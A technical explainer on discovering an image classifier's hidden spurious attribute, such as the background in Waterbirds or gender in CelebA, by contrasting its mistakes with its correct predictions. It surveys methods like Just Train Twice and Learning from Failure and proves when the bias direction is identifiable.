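# Finding a classifier's hidden bias from its correct and incorrect predictions

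## The problem: an unlabelled attribute that a classifier relies on

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "landbird" and "waterbird". It learns from pictures already labelled with their class. The pictures also differ in ways the labels don't record, such as the background, the lighting, or the gender of the person in the frame. When one of these properties correlates with the class in the training pictures, the classifier can use it to predict the class instead of using the features that define the class. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Most of its butterfly pictures also show flowers, and most of its pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, show a fisherman holding the fish. They also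 cite networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens specific to each hospital.

One way to find such a property is to compare the pictures the classifier gets right with those it gets wrong. If it relies on the background, the pictures it gets wrong should have unusual backgrounds for their class, and the comparison should reveal this even though nobody labelled the backgrounds.

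### The Waterbirds images

Much of the research on this problem uses the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds show an ocean or a natural lake, and the land backgrounds show a bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

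The class here is the type of bird. The background is the *hidden attribute*, an unlabelled property of the examples that the classifier may rely on. Every background in Waterbirds is in fact known, because it was pasted in, but researchers withhold this information from a method and use it afterwards to grade the result. The background is also a *spurious attribute* because it is correlated with the class in the training data but does not define it; a puffin in a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. The properties that do define the class, such as the bird's shape, are the *core features*.

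Two classes and two backgrounds make four *groups*, a group being all the examples that share one class and one value of the hidden attribute. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on guessing group labels from heatmaps of a classifier's decisions, gives their sizes:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
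| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Landbirds on land and waterbirds on water are *bias-aligned* examples, because their backgrounds fit the correlation that dominates the training data. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are *bias-conflicting*. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines bias-aligned examples as those that an imaginary rule that used only the hidden attribute would classify correctly, and bias-conflicting examples as those it would get wrong.

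Only 240 of the 4,795 training images are bias-conflicting. A program that classified images by background alone would be right on 95% of the training images, so average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a classifier recognises birds. Researchers usually report *worst-group accuracy* instead, which is the lowest accuracy in any group. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with the usual method of minimising the average loss over the training examples. Its average accuracy was 97.3%, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

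Worst-group accuracy on this dataset can be lower or higher than that 60.0%. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a single pass through the images, it was 6.7%, although average accuracy was still 93.8%. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% in the experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues and 76.8% in *ExMap*.

The second standard dataset is CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Sagawa and colleagues used hair colour (blond or dark) as the class and gender as the hidden attribute. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) counts only blond men as a bias-conflicting group, and they make up 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group.

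Low accuracy in one group does not prove that the network relies on the background, because it may never have learned to recognise birds well. To check this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different strengths of correlation between bird and background. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% when the two were unrelated in training, 73.8% with the usual 95% correlation, and 38.4% when every training bird stood on its matching background. The same three networks all scored between 93.7% and 94.7% on birds against plain grey, so they had learned the birds about equally well, and the differences came from the background's weight in the final decision. The researchers also found that the network's score for a class is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. Mistakes therefore typically occur when the background outweighs the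 bird, which is why they gather in the bias-conflicting groups.

A classifier does not learn to rely on every correlation in its training data. Nam and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit in 99% of cases, then tested them on images where colour and digit were unrelated. A network trained to name the digit scored 50.3%, against 96.4% for one trained without the correlation. When colour was the class and the digit was the hidden attribute, the correlation did almost no harm (99.97% against 100%). They interpret this to mean that a network relies on the hidden attribute only when it is easier to learn than the class. A search through a classifier's mistakes can at best find the attributes that affect its predictions.

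### What a direction is

In a neural network, the layers before the last turn each picture into a list of numbers called its *embedding*, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. The last layer computes the score for each class as *w·z + b*, where *z* is the embedding. It multiplies each number in *z* by a fixed weight from *w*, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b*.

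So if the background affects the score, changing the background must move *z* in a way that changes this weighted sum. Suppose the move is roughly the same for every bird. Then the background corresponds to a direction, and adding a single vector to the embedding of a puffin in a forest gives approximately the embedding of the same puffin at sea. The additive scores on Waterbirds are consistent with this but don't prove it, since scores can be additive without the embeddings moving in parallel.

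Some attributes are easier to isolate than others. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, split the embeddings of a Waterbirds classifier into ten component vectors per class and reliably found one that the background dominated. On CelebA, no component had a correlation with gender above 0.4. Gender in a face may be too diffuse for a single component to capture.

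The embedding can come from a network other than the classifier under study. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) prefer the embedding from CLIP, which places images and captions in one shared space. They worry that a classifier may have memorised its few bias-conflicting training examples, and so could embed them quite differently from new examples of the same kind.

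Researchers use the word "direction" for two different vectors, which are easy to confuse. The *displacement* is the difference between the averages of two groups, such as the mean embedding of the pictures with water minus the mean embedding of the pictures with land. The *boundary normal* is the vector perpendicular to the flat boundary that best separates the water pictures from the land pictures. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) distinguishes them by use, since moving a representation along the displacement switches the attribute to its other value, while the boundary normal is used to predict which value a representation has.

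A small example shows how much the displacement between two groups' averages can differ in direction from the normal of the boundary that best separates them. Suppose the embedding has two dimensions and a water background shifts every embedding by (1, 0). Embeddings also vary a little in all directions, with variance 0.1, and a lot along the diagonal (1, −1), with additional variance 1, due to the picture's brightness, for example. The displacement between the averages is still (1, 0), because bright and dark pictures are equally common in both groups. But for two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ and displacement δ, the best boundary's normal is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, which here points along (6, 5), about 40 degrees away from the displacement.

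The boundary normal tilts because (6, 5) is nearly perpendicular to the brightness diagonal, so brightness hardly affects measurements along it. This direction separates the two groups better, with their averages 2.3 standard deviations apart, compared with 1.3 along (1, 0). But moving a land picture's embedding along (6, 5) to simulate water would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the background.

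Real networks show the same divergence. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) added known attributes to images, such as a printed timestamp on photographs of skin lesions. They had each picture with and without the attribute, so they could compute the true shift in the embedding, which they did for three datasets and thirteen layers of one network. The displacement between averages was closer to the true shift in every layer, while the boundary normal was generally better at separating the pictures. In a language model, *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.069, or an angle of about 86 degrees, between a displacement and a boundary normal fitted to the same distinction, though both vectors separated the two sets of examples cleanly.

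### The task

Either vector is easy to compute when every picture comes with a note of its background. The task is to manage without the notes. Stated exactly:

- **Input.** A trained classifier *f*, which stays fixed, and an *audit set* of examples (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ) with class labels but no attribute labels. Running *f* on the audit set marks each prediction correct or incorrect. The misclassified examples form the *error set*.
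- **Output.** For each class, a direction *v* in some embedding space, or a score *s*(*x*) for each example, that tracks the hidden attribute. A direction always yields a score, namely *v·z*(*x*), where *z*(*x*) is the embedding of *x*.

A good score puts the bias-aligned examples of a class at one end and the bias-conflicting ones at the other. Yenamandra and colleagues describe the goal as finding the bias-conflicting groups, which can be done by applying a cut-off to the score. Whether the correct and incorrect marks are enough to determine the direction depends on assumptions about how the attribute and the errors are distributed.

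Comparing wrong answers with right ones separately for each class matters because the bias-conflicting pictures are landbirds with water and waterbirds with land. Pooling the classes would mix two opposite contrasts, which would partly cancel. Jain and colleagues and Vitry and colleagues both work class by class for their main results.

The audit set must also contain only examples the classifier did not train on. When Sagawa and colleagues trained classifiers in the ordinary way, accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, which leaves almost no mistakes to study. The audit set need not resemble the training data. Vitry and colleagues allow for relabelled pictures from deployment or a set assembled as a stress test.

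The composition of the audit set matters a lot in practice. The Waterbirds validation set spreads each class evenly over the two backgrounds, but Sagawa and colleagues warn that a typical application would not have such a balanced set. If they had drawn the 1,199 validation images in the same proportions as the training images, there would be about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. A classifier that got 60% of those 14 right would make five or six mistakes on them, which is very little data for estimating a direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions.

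### What the direction is for

The most immediate use of the direction is to name the bias. A person can't interpret a vector of several hundred numbers, but the pictures with the highest and lowest scores often have something visible in common. Jain and colleagues also use CLIP to rank candidate captions by how well they align with the direction.

A name is still only a guess about what the classifier responds to, so the next step is to test it. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) uses the classifier's mistakes to find candidate attributes. It then edits the pictures to change those attributes, for instance by replacing the background, and measures how much the classifier's score changes compared with edits that should make no difference.

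The best-known ways of repairing a classifier by retraining it work well but need group labels. Sagawa and colleagues minimise the loss in the worst group instead of the average loss, which requires a group label for every training example. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain only the last layer, on a small group-labelled set in which all groups are equally common. These two methods reach 90.7% and 92.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, according to figures that *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) collects from earlier papers. *Just Train Twice* (2021) gives extra weight to the training examples that a first classifier got wrong, so it needs no group labels for training. It still needs them for the validation set, and it reaches 86.7%.

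A score that tracks the hidden attribute could replace the missing labels. One could split each class at some cut-off score, treat the two parts as groups, and retrain as before. Guessed groups can be good enough for this. *ExMap* clustered heatmaps to obtain groups without any attribute labels, and last-layer retraining on those groups gave 92.5% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Garg and colleagues list 92.1% and 86.9% for last-layer retraining with annotated groups.

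## Why mistakes carry information about the hidden attribute

A classifier that relies on the background is wrong more often on bias-conflicting examples than on bias-aligned ones. But bias-conflicting examples are rare, so they could still make up a small share of its errors. Bayes' rule gives that share from each group's frequency and error rate.

Let ρ be the share of bias-aligned examples in the audit set, *a* the classifier's error rate on them, and *c* its error rate on the bias-conflicting examples. Aligned mistakes then make up a fraction *a*ρ of the audit set, and conflicting mistakes a fraction *c*(1 − ρ). The share of bias-conflicting examples among all the mistakes is therefore

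*c*(1 − ρ) / [*a*ρ + *c*(1 − ρ)].

If the two error rates are equal, the share of conflicting examples among the mistakes is 1 − ρ, the same as in the whole audit set, so the mistakes carry no information about the attribute. If *c* is larger than *a*, conflicting examples are more common among the mistakes than among the correct predictions.

### How enriched the error set is

Garg and colleagues prove a special case, which they call minority enrichment. They suppose that the classifier's answer in a two-class problem matches the hidden attribute except with some small probability ε. On Waterbirds, this would be a classifier that answers "waterbird" for nearly every picture with water. It gets an aligned example wrong only when its answer departs from the background, so *a* = ε. It gets a conflicting example wrong whenever its answer follows the background, so *c* = 1 − ε. The share becomes

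(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, conflicting examples make up 0.049/0.068, or about 72%, of the mistakes. They make up 5% of the data, so they are about 14 times as common among the mistakes as in the data overall.

The theorem states its assumption for the data as a whole, while the proof applies ε separately to the aligned and the conflicting examples. This difference matters little here, because if the classifier departed from the background on 2% of all examples, all of them aligned, conflicting examples would still make up 71% of its mistakes. Any other division of the departures would make that share higher. The value of ε is a bigger concern. When Garg and colleagues trained a Waterbirds classifier for a single pass through the data, it got 81% of the test images in its worst group wrong, not the 98% that an ε of 2% implies.

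Fully trained classifiers usually rely on the attribute less than that. Suppose the error rates are 5% on aligned examples and 40% on conflicting ones. Out of 1,000 examples, the 950 aligned ones produce 47.5 mistakes on average and the 50 conflicting ones produce 20, so only about 30% of the mistakes are conflicting. Conflicting examples would make up most of the mistakes only if *c* were more than 19 times *a*. Someone who looked only at the mistakes might well see nothing unusual about their backgrounds. It is more useful to compare the mistakes with the correct predictions, of which only about 3% are conflicting. Whether this difference is enough to recover a direction depends on how the other features are spread among the mistakes.

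In an audit set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting examples, the same error rates would make 89% of the mistakes conflicting.

### Sorting examples by correctness

Garg and colleagues use this enrichment to build a classifier they call a *neural classification tree*. It starts with one node per class. After one to three passes through the training data, each node splits into an "easy" node for the examples the network classified correctly and a "hard" node for those it misclassified. A further round can split the nodes again, and no round uses attribute labels to sort the examples. After a split, the network trains for much longer to predict the new nodes, so on Waterbirds it has four possible outputs instead of two. For a new picture, the node with the highest score gives both a class and a guess at whether the picture is bias-aligned.

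The researchers then checked where the known groups had ended up after the first split, on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Group without the usual cue | Share in its hard node | Group with the usual cue | Share in its easy node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 82.2% | Landbirds on land | 92.3% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 74.4% | Waterbirds on water | 89.5% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 73.3% | Blond women | 74.2% |
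| ISIC | Benign lesions without a coloured patch | 47.3% | Benign lesions with a patch | 99.7% |
| UMNIST | Digit 8 | 71.4% | Digits 5, 6, 7 and 9 | 86.4% |
| Coloured digits | Digits in another class's colour | 83.7% | Digits in their own class's colour | 98.7% |

ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. The task in UMNIST is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the training set contains only a twentieth of the usual number of 8s. ISIC gives the weakest result. Its "conflicting" group is not rare, since the training set has 9,861 benign lesions without a patch and 7,420 with one.

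These percentages are the share of each group that reached a node, and a node can hold most of a small group and still consist mainly of other examples. Up to 7.7% of the landbirds on land may have gone to the hard landbird node. In the Waterbirds test set, where the two landbird groups are the same size, at least 91% of the landbirds in that node would then be on water. With the training set's proportions, that minimum would drop to 36%. The same calculation for blond men, also with training proportions, gives a minimum of only about 15%. The tree does concentrate the conflicting groups, but its hard nodes are not reliable lists of conflicting examples.

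### Where the mistakes come from

Sorting images by whether the network classified them correctly requires some mistakes, but a fully trained network makes hardly any on its training images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that networks often fitted even the conflicting training images perfectly, although their worst-group accuracy on new images was below 10% in several cases.

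The most direct remedy is to collect the mistakes on held-out images. *Just Train Twice* reports the test accuracy of an ordinarily trained network in each Waterbirds group. The network misclassified 27.4% of waterbirds on land and 3.7% of those on water, compared with 26.7% of landbirds on water and 0.7% of those on land. At these rates, in an audit set with the same group proportions as the training set, roughly 28% of the mistakes on waterbirds and 67% of the mistakes on landbirds would be on images where the background conflicts with the bird type. In a balanced audit set, these shares would be roughly 88% and 97%.

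Holding out images leaves less data for training and makes the rare groups even smaller. Garg and colleagues describe a method called XRM that avoids this by training two networks on separate halves of the training data and using the confident mistakes that each makes on the other's half.

### Stopping early

*Just Train Twice* instead collects mistakes on the training images before the network fits them. It trains a first network normally for a limited number of passes and records every training example that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a set that repeats each of those examples many times (50 for Waterbirds).

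The paper reports how much more common each group is among the mistakes than in the training set. Together with the group sizes, this gives approximate counts:

| Group | Training images | Misclassified | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | about 4 | 0.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | about 68 | 37% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 49 | 87.5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | about 136 | 13% |

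About 46% of the mistakes are bias-conflicting, but the share differs widely between the two classes. About 94% of the mistakes on landbirds are pictures with water, while only about a quarter of the mistakes on waterbirds are pictures with land. The network got 87.5% of the waterbird pictures with land wrong, but there were only 56 of them, so they produced fewer mistakes than the thousand waterbird pictures with water, where the error rate was 13%.

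The researchers suspect that this happens because waterbirds are the rarer class, at 23% of the training images. A network stopped early in training still tends not to predict "waterbird". The problem is worse in CelebA, where the error set contained 94.7% of the blond men, but they made up only 9.4% of the set and blond women made up about three quarters. An error set from early in training therefore mixes the effects of the hidden attribute and an uncommon class. Comparing examples within a class removes the difference between the classes, but the error set still contains the blond women, so the contrast between men and women among blond mistakes stays weak.

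At least for retraining, nearly all the useful information in the Waterbirds error set was in how many examples of each group it contained, rather than in the particular examples. When the researchers replaced each example with a random one from the same group, the second network's worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 86.7% to 86.0%.

The method depends heavily on when the first network stops training. On Waterbirds, it worked well after 40 to 60 passes and worse after fewer or more. Updating the error set as the second network learned also lowered worst-group accuracy, which was 77.1% with an update every 10 passes and 88.6% with one every 50.

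Choosing the stopping time therefore poses a problem, because it requires validation images with group labels. When the researchers chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% from ordinary training. Few labels are needed, since 119 labelled validation images gave 86.9%. But someone who doesn't know the hidden attribute can't label any images with it.

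### Amplifying the bias

*Learning from Failure*, the earlier method of Nam and colleagues, trains two networks side by side and deliberately makes the first one as biased as possible. It does not rely on stopping training at the right time.

Training normally minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Nam and colleagues train the first network with the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, with *q* between 0 and 1. This multiplies each example's ordinary gradient, which determines how strongly the example changes the network, by *p*^*q*. With *q* = 0.5, an example with *p* = 0.81 keeps 90% of its influence, while one with *p* = 0.01 keeps 10%. Training therefore reinforces whatever rule the network learns first, and examples that contradict the rule do little to correct it.

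The second network trains on all the examples, each weighted by

*L*₁ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂),

where *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the example's cross-entropy losses under the first and second network. If a digit in the wrong colour has losses of 4 and 0.5, it gets a weight of 0.89. If a digit in the usual colour has losses of 0.05 and 0.2, it gets 0.2. The method thus replaces the division into correct and incorrect with a score for how much harder an example is for the biased network.

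The amplification is essential. On the coloured digits from the previous section, an ordinary network classified about half of the conflicting images correctly. The amplified network did little better than guessing on them, so its mistakes included nearly all of them. On images where colour and digit were unrelated, the second network reached 74.0% accuracy with the amplified network as its guide, but only 49.9% with an ordinary network as its guide, no better than the 50.3% from ordinary training. For small photographs of objects in which the type of image corruption matched the object, the corresponding accuracies were 41.4% with the amplified guide, 25.2% with the ordinary guide and 22.7% with ordinary training.

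The mistakes of a network deliberately trained to be biased reveal which attribute is easy to learn from the data. The classifier someone wants to audit may rely on that attribute much less. Mistakes from a network whose training stopped early have the same limitation, but to a lesser degree.

### Choosing the moment to read off the mistakes

Nahon, Nguyen and Tartaglione (2023), in *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells*, object that the first features a network learns are not guaranteed to be the biased ones. They assume only that the network adapts to the bias at some point in training, and use its embeddings to look for that point.

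After each pass through the data, they average the embeddings of the correctly classified examples in each class to get that class's centre. The points closer to that centre than to any other form the class's Voronoi cell. For each misclassified example, they measure the distance to the flat boundary halfway between the centres of the predicted class and the true class. They divide this distance by the average length of the two centre vectors, because a common form of regularisation shrinks all embeddings during training. They choose the moment when the average of these scaled distances over the misclassified examples is largest.

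The method assumes that ordinary mistakes lie close to the boundary, so an example far inside the wrong cell must share something substantial with the other class. It takes this shared feature to be the hidden attribute. At the chosen point in training, it treats correctly classified examples as bias-aligned and misclassified ones as bias-conflicting. Choosing that point requires no attribute labels, unlike choosing the stopping time in *Just Train Twice*.

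They checked the choice on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where the true colours are known. Over training, the average distance roughly tracked the share of misclassified examples whose predicted class matched their colour, and both peaked within about the first pass through the training data. So the bias came first in this test, though the method doesn't require it to.

A harder test gave each digit two background colours. The left colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, and the right colour in 95%. An ordinary network relied mainly on the left colour, with 27.5% accuracy when only that colour conflicted with the digit and 97.1% when only the right one did. *Learning from Failure* had the opposite problem, with 98.6% and 4.7% in the same two cases. Nahon and colleagues' method reached 77.5% and 90.9%. Its advantage fits the objection they started from, since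 a method that amplifies the attribute a network learns first can miss one it learns later.

The method still needs conflicting examples. When 99.9% of the digits matched a single background colour, only 60 training images conflicted, and the final network's accuracy was 58.7%, with a standard deviation of 21.8 points across three runs. A smaller learning rate raised the accuracy to 72.6%. The researchers expect the method to fail if every training example is aligned, because there would be no conflicting mistakes to find.

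### The premise that the hidden attribute is easier to learn

All of these methods need a point in training when the network has learned the spurious attribute but has not yet learned the core features well enough to override it. Researchers usually expect such a point because the spurious attribute is easier to learn.

Nam and colleagues support this with measurements of the loss during training. When colour was the hidden attribute and the digit was the class, the loss on aligned images fell quickly to almost zero. The loss on conflicting images rose at first and began to fall only once the aligned images were nearly fitted. When the digit was the hidden attribute and colour was the class, the correlation did almost no harm, and the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable.

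Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, work out the conditions for a simple network with two layers. In their model, each example is the sum of a core vector **v**_c, a spurious vector **v**_s and random noise. During the first steps of training, the contribution of the core feature to the network's output grows in proportion to

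‖**v**_c‖² · (share of the training examples that belong to the class).

The contribution of the spurious feature grows in proportion to

‖**v**_s‖² · (share that have the feature and belong to the class − share that have it and belong to the other class).

For two classes of equal size and a 95% correlation, the factor is 0.5 for the core feature and 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45 for the spurious feature. The background's contribution therefore grows faster than the bird's only if the squared length of the background feature is at least about 1.1 times that of the bird feature. This is one exact sense in which the background has to be "easier". The two contributions add in an aligned example and oppose each other in a conflicting one. If the background's contribution is larger, the network gets the conflicting examples wrong, ignoring noise.

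Noise becomes decisive a little later, when the network has learned the best linear rule it can. Let *R* be the standard deviation of a feature's noise divided by the feature's length, written *R*_c for the core feature and *R*_s for the spurious one. If the classes are balanced and the conflicting groups are small, the core feature contributes at most about √2 · *R*_s/*R*_c on aligned examples, on a scale where the two classes are +1 and −1. If the core feature is ten times as noisy as the spurious one by this measure, it contributes at most about 0.14. This seems a reasonable description of birds in varied poses against fairly uniform water, although real photographs aren't sums of perpendicular vectors.

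Yang and colleagues' experiments agree with the theory. On coloured digits, the network's output depended almost entirely on colour for the first two passes through the training data. They also trained a network from scratch on a subset of ImageNet with no known spurious attribute. By the eighth pass, its outputs separated the insect pictures into two clusters, one full of pictures with green leaves. Heatmaps showed that the network still responded to the leaves when training had finished. This is better evidence than the digit experiment because nobody had planted the correlation.

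Their own method clusters the network's outputs and does not use mistakes. After labelling the backgrounds by hand, they found that the clusters recovered 92.8% of the minority examples in the ImageNet subset, compared with 82.6% for the error set of *Just Train Twice*. An output contains more information than whether the prediction was correct, since it can shift towards the wrong class without crossing the decision boundary.

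However, conflicting examples do not all behave alike. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses the growth of an example's margin (the amount by which the output favours the correct class) in another simplified model. This growth always slows down for aligned examples, but for a conflicting example it can speed up or slow down, depending on the strength of its core and spurious features. Using a single stopping time will therefore identify some conflicting examples and miss others.

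The premise is weakest for UMNIST. Ordinary training already reaches 93.9% worst-group accuracy on it, so the digit 8 is not very hard to learn despite being rare. Garg and colleagues report that their first round of training classified many of the 8s correctly and sent them to the easy node. A method that uses only mistakes can't find those 8s.

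## When the direction is identifiable

The difference between a classifier's mistakes and its correct predictions can point in the wrong direction even when the mistakes contain many more bias-conflicting examples. For instance, if the mistakes are also blurrier, part of the difference is blur. The hidden attribute's direction is *identifiable* if the distribution of the observed data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would be enough to find it.

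Two conditions together are enough to identify the direction. Under the *uniformity condition*, the classifier is equally likely to get every example in a group wrong, whatever the example's other features, which makes it possible to recover the difference between the two groups of a class. Under the *independence condition*, the hidden attribute is statistically independent of all other features within a class, so the two groups differ only in that attribute.

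### Mistakes and correct predictions as two mixtures

Take a single class *y*, such as the waterbirds. Let *b* = 1 for the bias-conflicting examples, which are on land, and *b* = 0 for the bias-aligned ones, which are on water. Let *e*₁ and *e*₀ be the classifier's error rates in these two groups. Someone who has the picture *x* but not the value of *b* can find the probability of an error by averaging over the two possibilities:

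P(error | *x*, *y*) = P(error | *x*, *y*, *b* = 0) · P(*b* = 0 | *x*, *y*) + P(error | *x*, *y*, *b* = 1) · P(*b* = 1 | *x*, *y*).

Under the uniformity condition, the other features in *x* make no difference to the error probability within a group, so the two error probabilities on the right are simply *e*₀ and *e*₁. The probabilities of *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 add up to one, which gives

P(error | *x*, *y*) = *e*₀ + (*e*₁ − *e*₀) · P(*b* = 1 | *x*, *y*).

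If *e*₁ is larger than *e*₀, ranking the waterbirds by their probability of an error is the same as ranking them by the probability that the background is land. With the error rates of 5% and 40% from the earlier example, a picture that certainly shows water has an error probability of 5%, one that certainly shows land has 40%, and one that is equally likely to show either has 22.5%.

The marks "correct" and "incorrect" can also serve as unreliable labels for the background, with "incorrect" standing for land. A waterbird on water gets the wrong background label with probability *e*₀, and a waterbird on land does with probability 1 − *e*₁. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, use a formula of the same form for labels flipped at random at fixed rates, so results about learning from such labels carry over to this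 problem.

Under the uniformity condition, the classifier is equally likely to get each waterbird on land wrong, so the ones it gets wrong and the ones it gets right are both random samples of all waterbirds on land. The same is true of waterbirds on water. The mistakes and the correct predictions are therefore mixtures of the same two populations and differ only in their proportions.

Let *m* be the share of bias-conflicting examples among the mistakes, and *k* their share among the correct predictions. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average embeddings of the conflicting and the aligned group. The mistakes then have the average *m*μ₁ + (1 − *m*)μ₀, and the correct predictions have the average *k*μ₁ + (1 − *k*)μ₀. Subtracting the second from the first gives

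average of mistakes − average of correct predictions = (*m* − *k*)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The right-hand side is the displacement between the two groups multiplied by a number. Both averages therefore lie on the line segment joining μ₀ and μ₁. We don't know where on the segment they lie, but two points are enough to find its direction.

The uniformity condition depends on how errors spread within a group, not on the groups' sizes. Some methods instead take balanced groups as their reference point. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), for example, treats a class's average embedding as unbiased when it gives both values of the attribute equal weight. A set in which 95% of the examples are aligned can satisfy the uniformity condition, while an audit set with equal groups can violate it if the classifier misses the birds that are hard to see.

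### Why one mixture is not enough

Without the correct and incorrect marks, the waterbirds in the audit set would form a single mixture. *On the Minimal Supervision for Training Any Binary Classifier* (Lu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) proves that a single unlabelled mixture is not enough for an unbiased estimate of how well an arbitrary classifier separates the two populations. Two mixtures are enough if their proportions differ and are known. The marks provide the second mixture but not its proportions.

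The alternative with a single mixture is to cluster the examples and hope that the clusters match the groups. du Plessis and Sugiyama (2013), in *Clustering Unclustered Data*, compare this with using two mixtures. They show that the difference between the two mixtures' densities is proportional to the difference between the densities of the pure populations. In the notation used here, at every point of the embedding space,

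density of mistakes − density of correct predictions = (*m* − *k*) · (density of conflicting examples − density of aligned examples).

They then tested this on small datasets, drawing 40 examples from each of two mixtures. One population made up 20% of one mixture and 80% of the other. On diabetes data, their method assigned 24.6% of the examples to the wrong population, compared with 37.2% for *k*-means, a standard clustering method. They explain the advantage with thyroid data, where the "diseased" population includes patients with either an overactive or an underactive thyroid. Clustering may split these patients into two groups, but comparing the mixtures does not require each population to form one cluster. The land backgrounds in Waterbirds might pose the same difficulty for clustering, because they include both bamboo and broadleaf forests.

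### Separating the mixtures separates the groups

The averages give the displacement, and a result from particle physics covers the other kind of direction, the boundary normal. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider want to tell whether a spray of particles started from a quark or a gluon, but their samples of real collisions contain both kinds. Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017), in *Classification without labels*, propose training a classifier to tell one mixed sample from another and then using it unchanged to tell quarks from gluons. They prove that the best separator of two mixtures is also the best separator of the pure populations, as long as the mixtures have different proportions.

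The proof starts from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics. The best way to tell two populations apart is to rank the examples by their likelihood ratio, which is the density of one population at that point divided by the density of the other. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio of conflicting to aligned examples. Dividing the density of the mistakes by that of the correct predictions, and then dividing top and bottom by the density of the aligned examples, gives the likelihood ratio of the two mixtures:

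(*mL* + 1 − *m*) / (*kL* + 1 − *k*).

The derivative of this expression with respect to *L* is (*m* − *k*)/(*kL* + 1 − *k*)², which is positive whenever *m* is larger than *k*. The mixtures' ratio then rises with *L*, so both ratios put the examples in the same order and define the same separator, apart from the choice of cut-off. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the order is reversed.

For two Gaussian groups with the same covariance matrix, the best boundary between them is flat. The best boundary between the mistakes and the correct predictions then has the same normal vector, so with unlimited data both the displacement and the normal vector are identifiable. The theorem covers only two populations, so it does not apply directly to an attribute with three or more values.

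Metodiev and colleagues note that the result holds only in the limit of infinite data. The signal is weaker than with true attribute labels. With *m* = 30% and *k* = 3%, the likelihood ratio of the mixtures always lies between about 0.7 and 9, even for pictures whose background is unmistakable. Noisy labels introduce a factor of 1/(*m* − *k*) into the error bounds that Menon and colleagues derive. This factor is about 3.8 in the example, compared with 1.4 for a classifier that follows the background in 98% of cases.

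A common measure of how well a score predicts the mistakes is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct prediction, where 0.5 is chance level. Menon and colleagues derive a formula under which a score that identified the background perfectly would have an AUC of (1 + *m* − *k*)/2. That is about 0.86 for the classifier that nearly always follows the background, but only 0.63 for the one with error rates of 5% and 40%. A score that predicts mistakes poorly may therefore still identify the hidden attribute very well.

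Random label noise reduced the AUC only slightly in their experiments. They flipped 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other, trained on the noisy labels and tested on clean ones. The AUC fell from 99.1% to 98.8% on handwritten digits and from 97.5% to 95.1% on a spam dataset. These noise levels are comparable to those of the example classifier, since the difference corresponding to *e*₁ − *e*₀ is 0.4 in the experiments and 0.35 in the example. However, the researchers flipped the labels at random, so the uniformity condition held by construction. The experiments show that the condition's consequences still hold with limited data, but they don't test whether real mistakes satisfy it.

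### What the marks leave undetermined

Even if the uniformity condition holds exactly, the difference between the averages gives only the direction from the group with fewer errors to the group with more. We must also assume that the group with more errors is the bias-conflicting one. Du Plessis and Sugiyama stress that comparing two mixtures recovers the two populations but not which is which. The sign of the difference also flips between the waterbirds and the landbirds.

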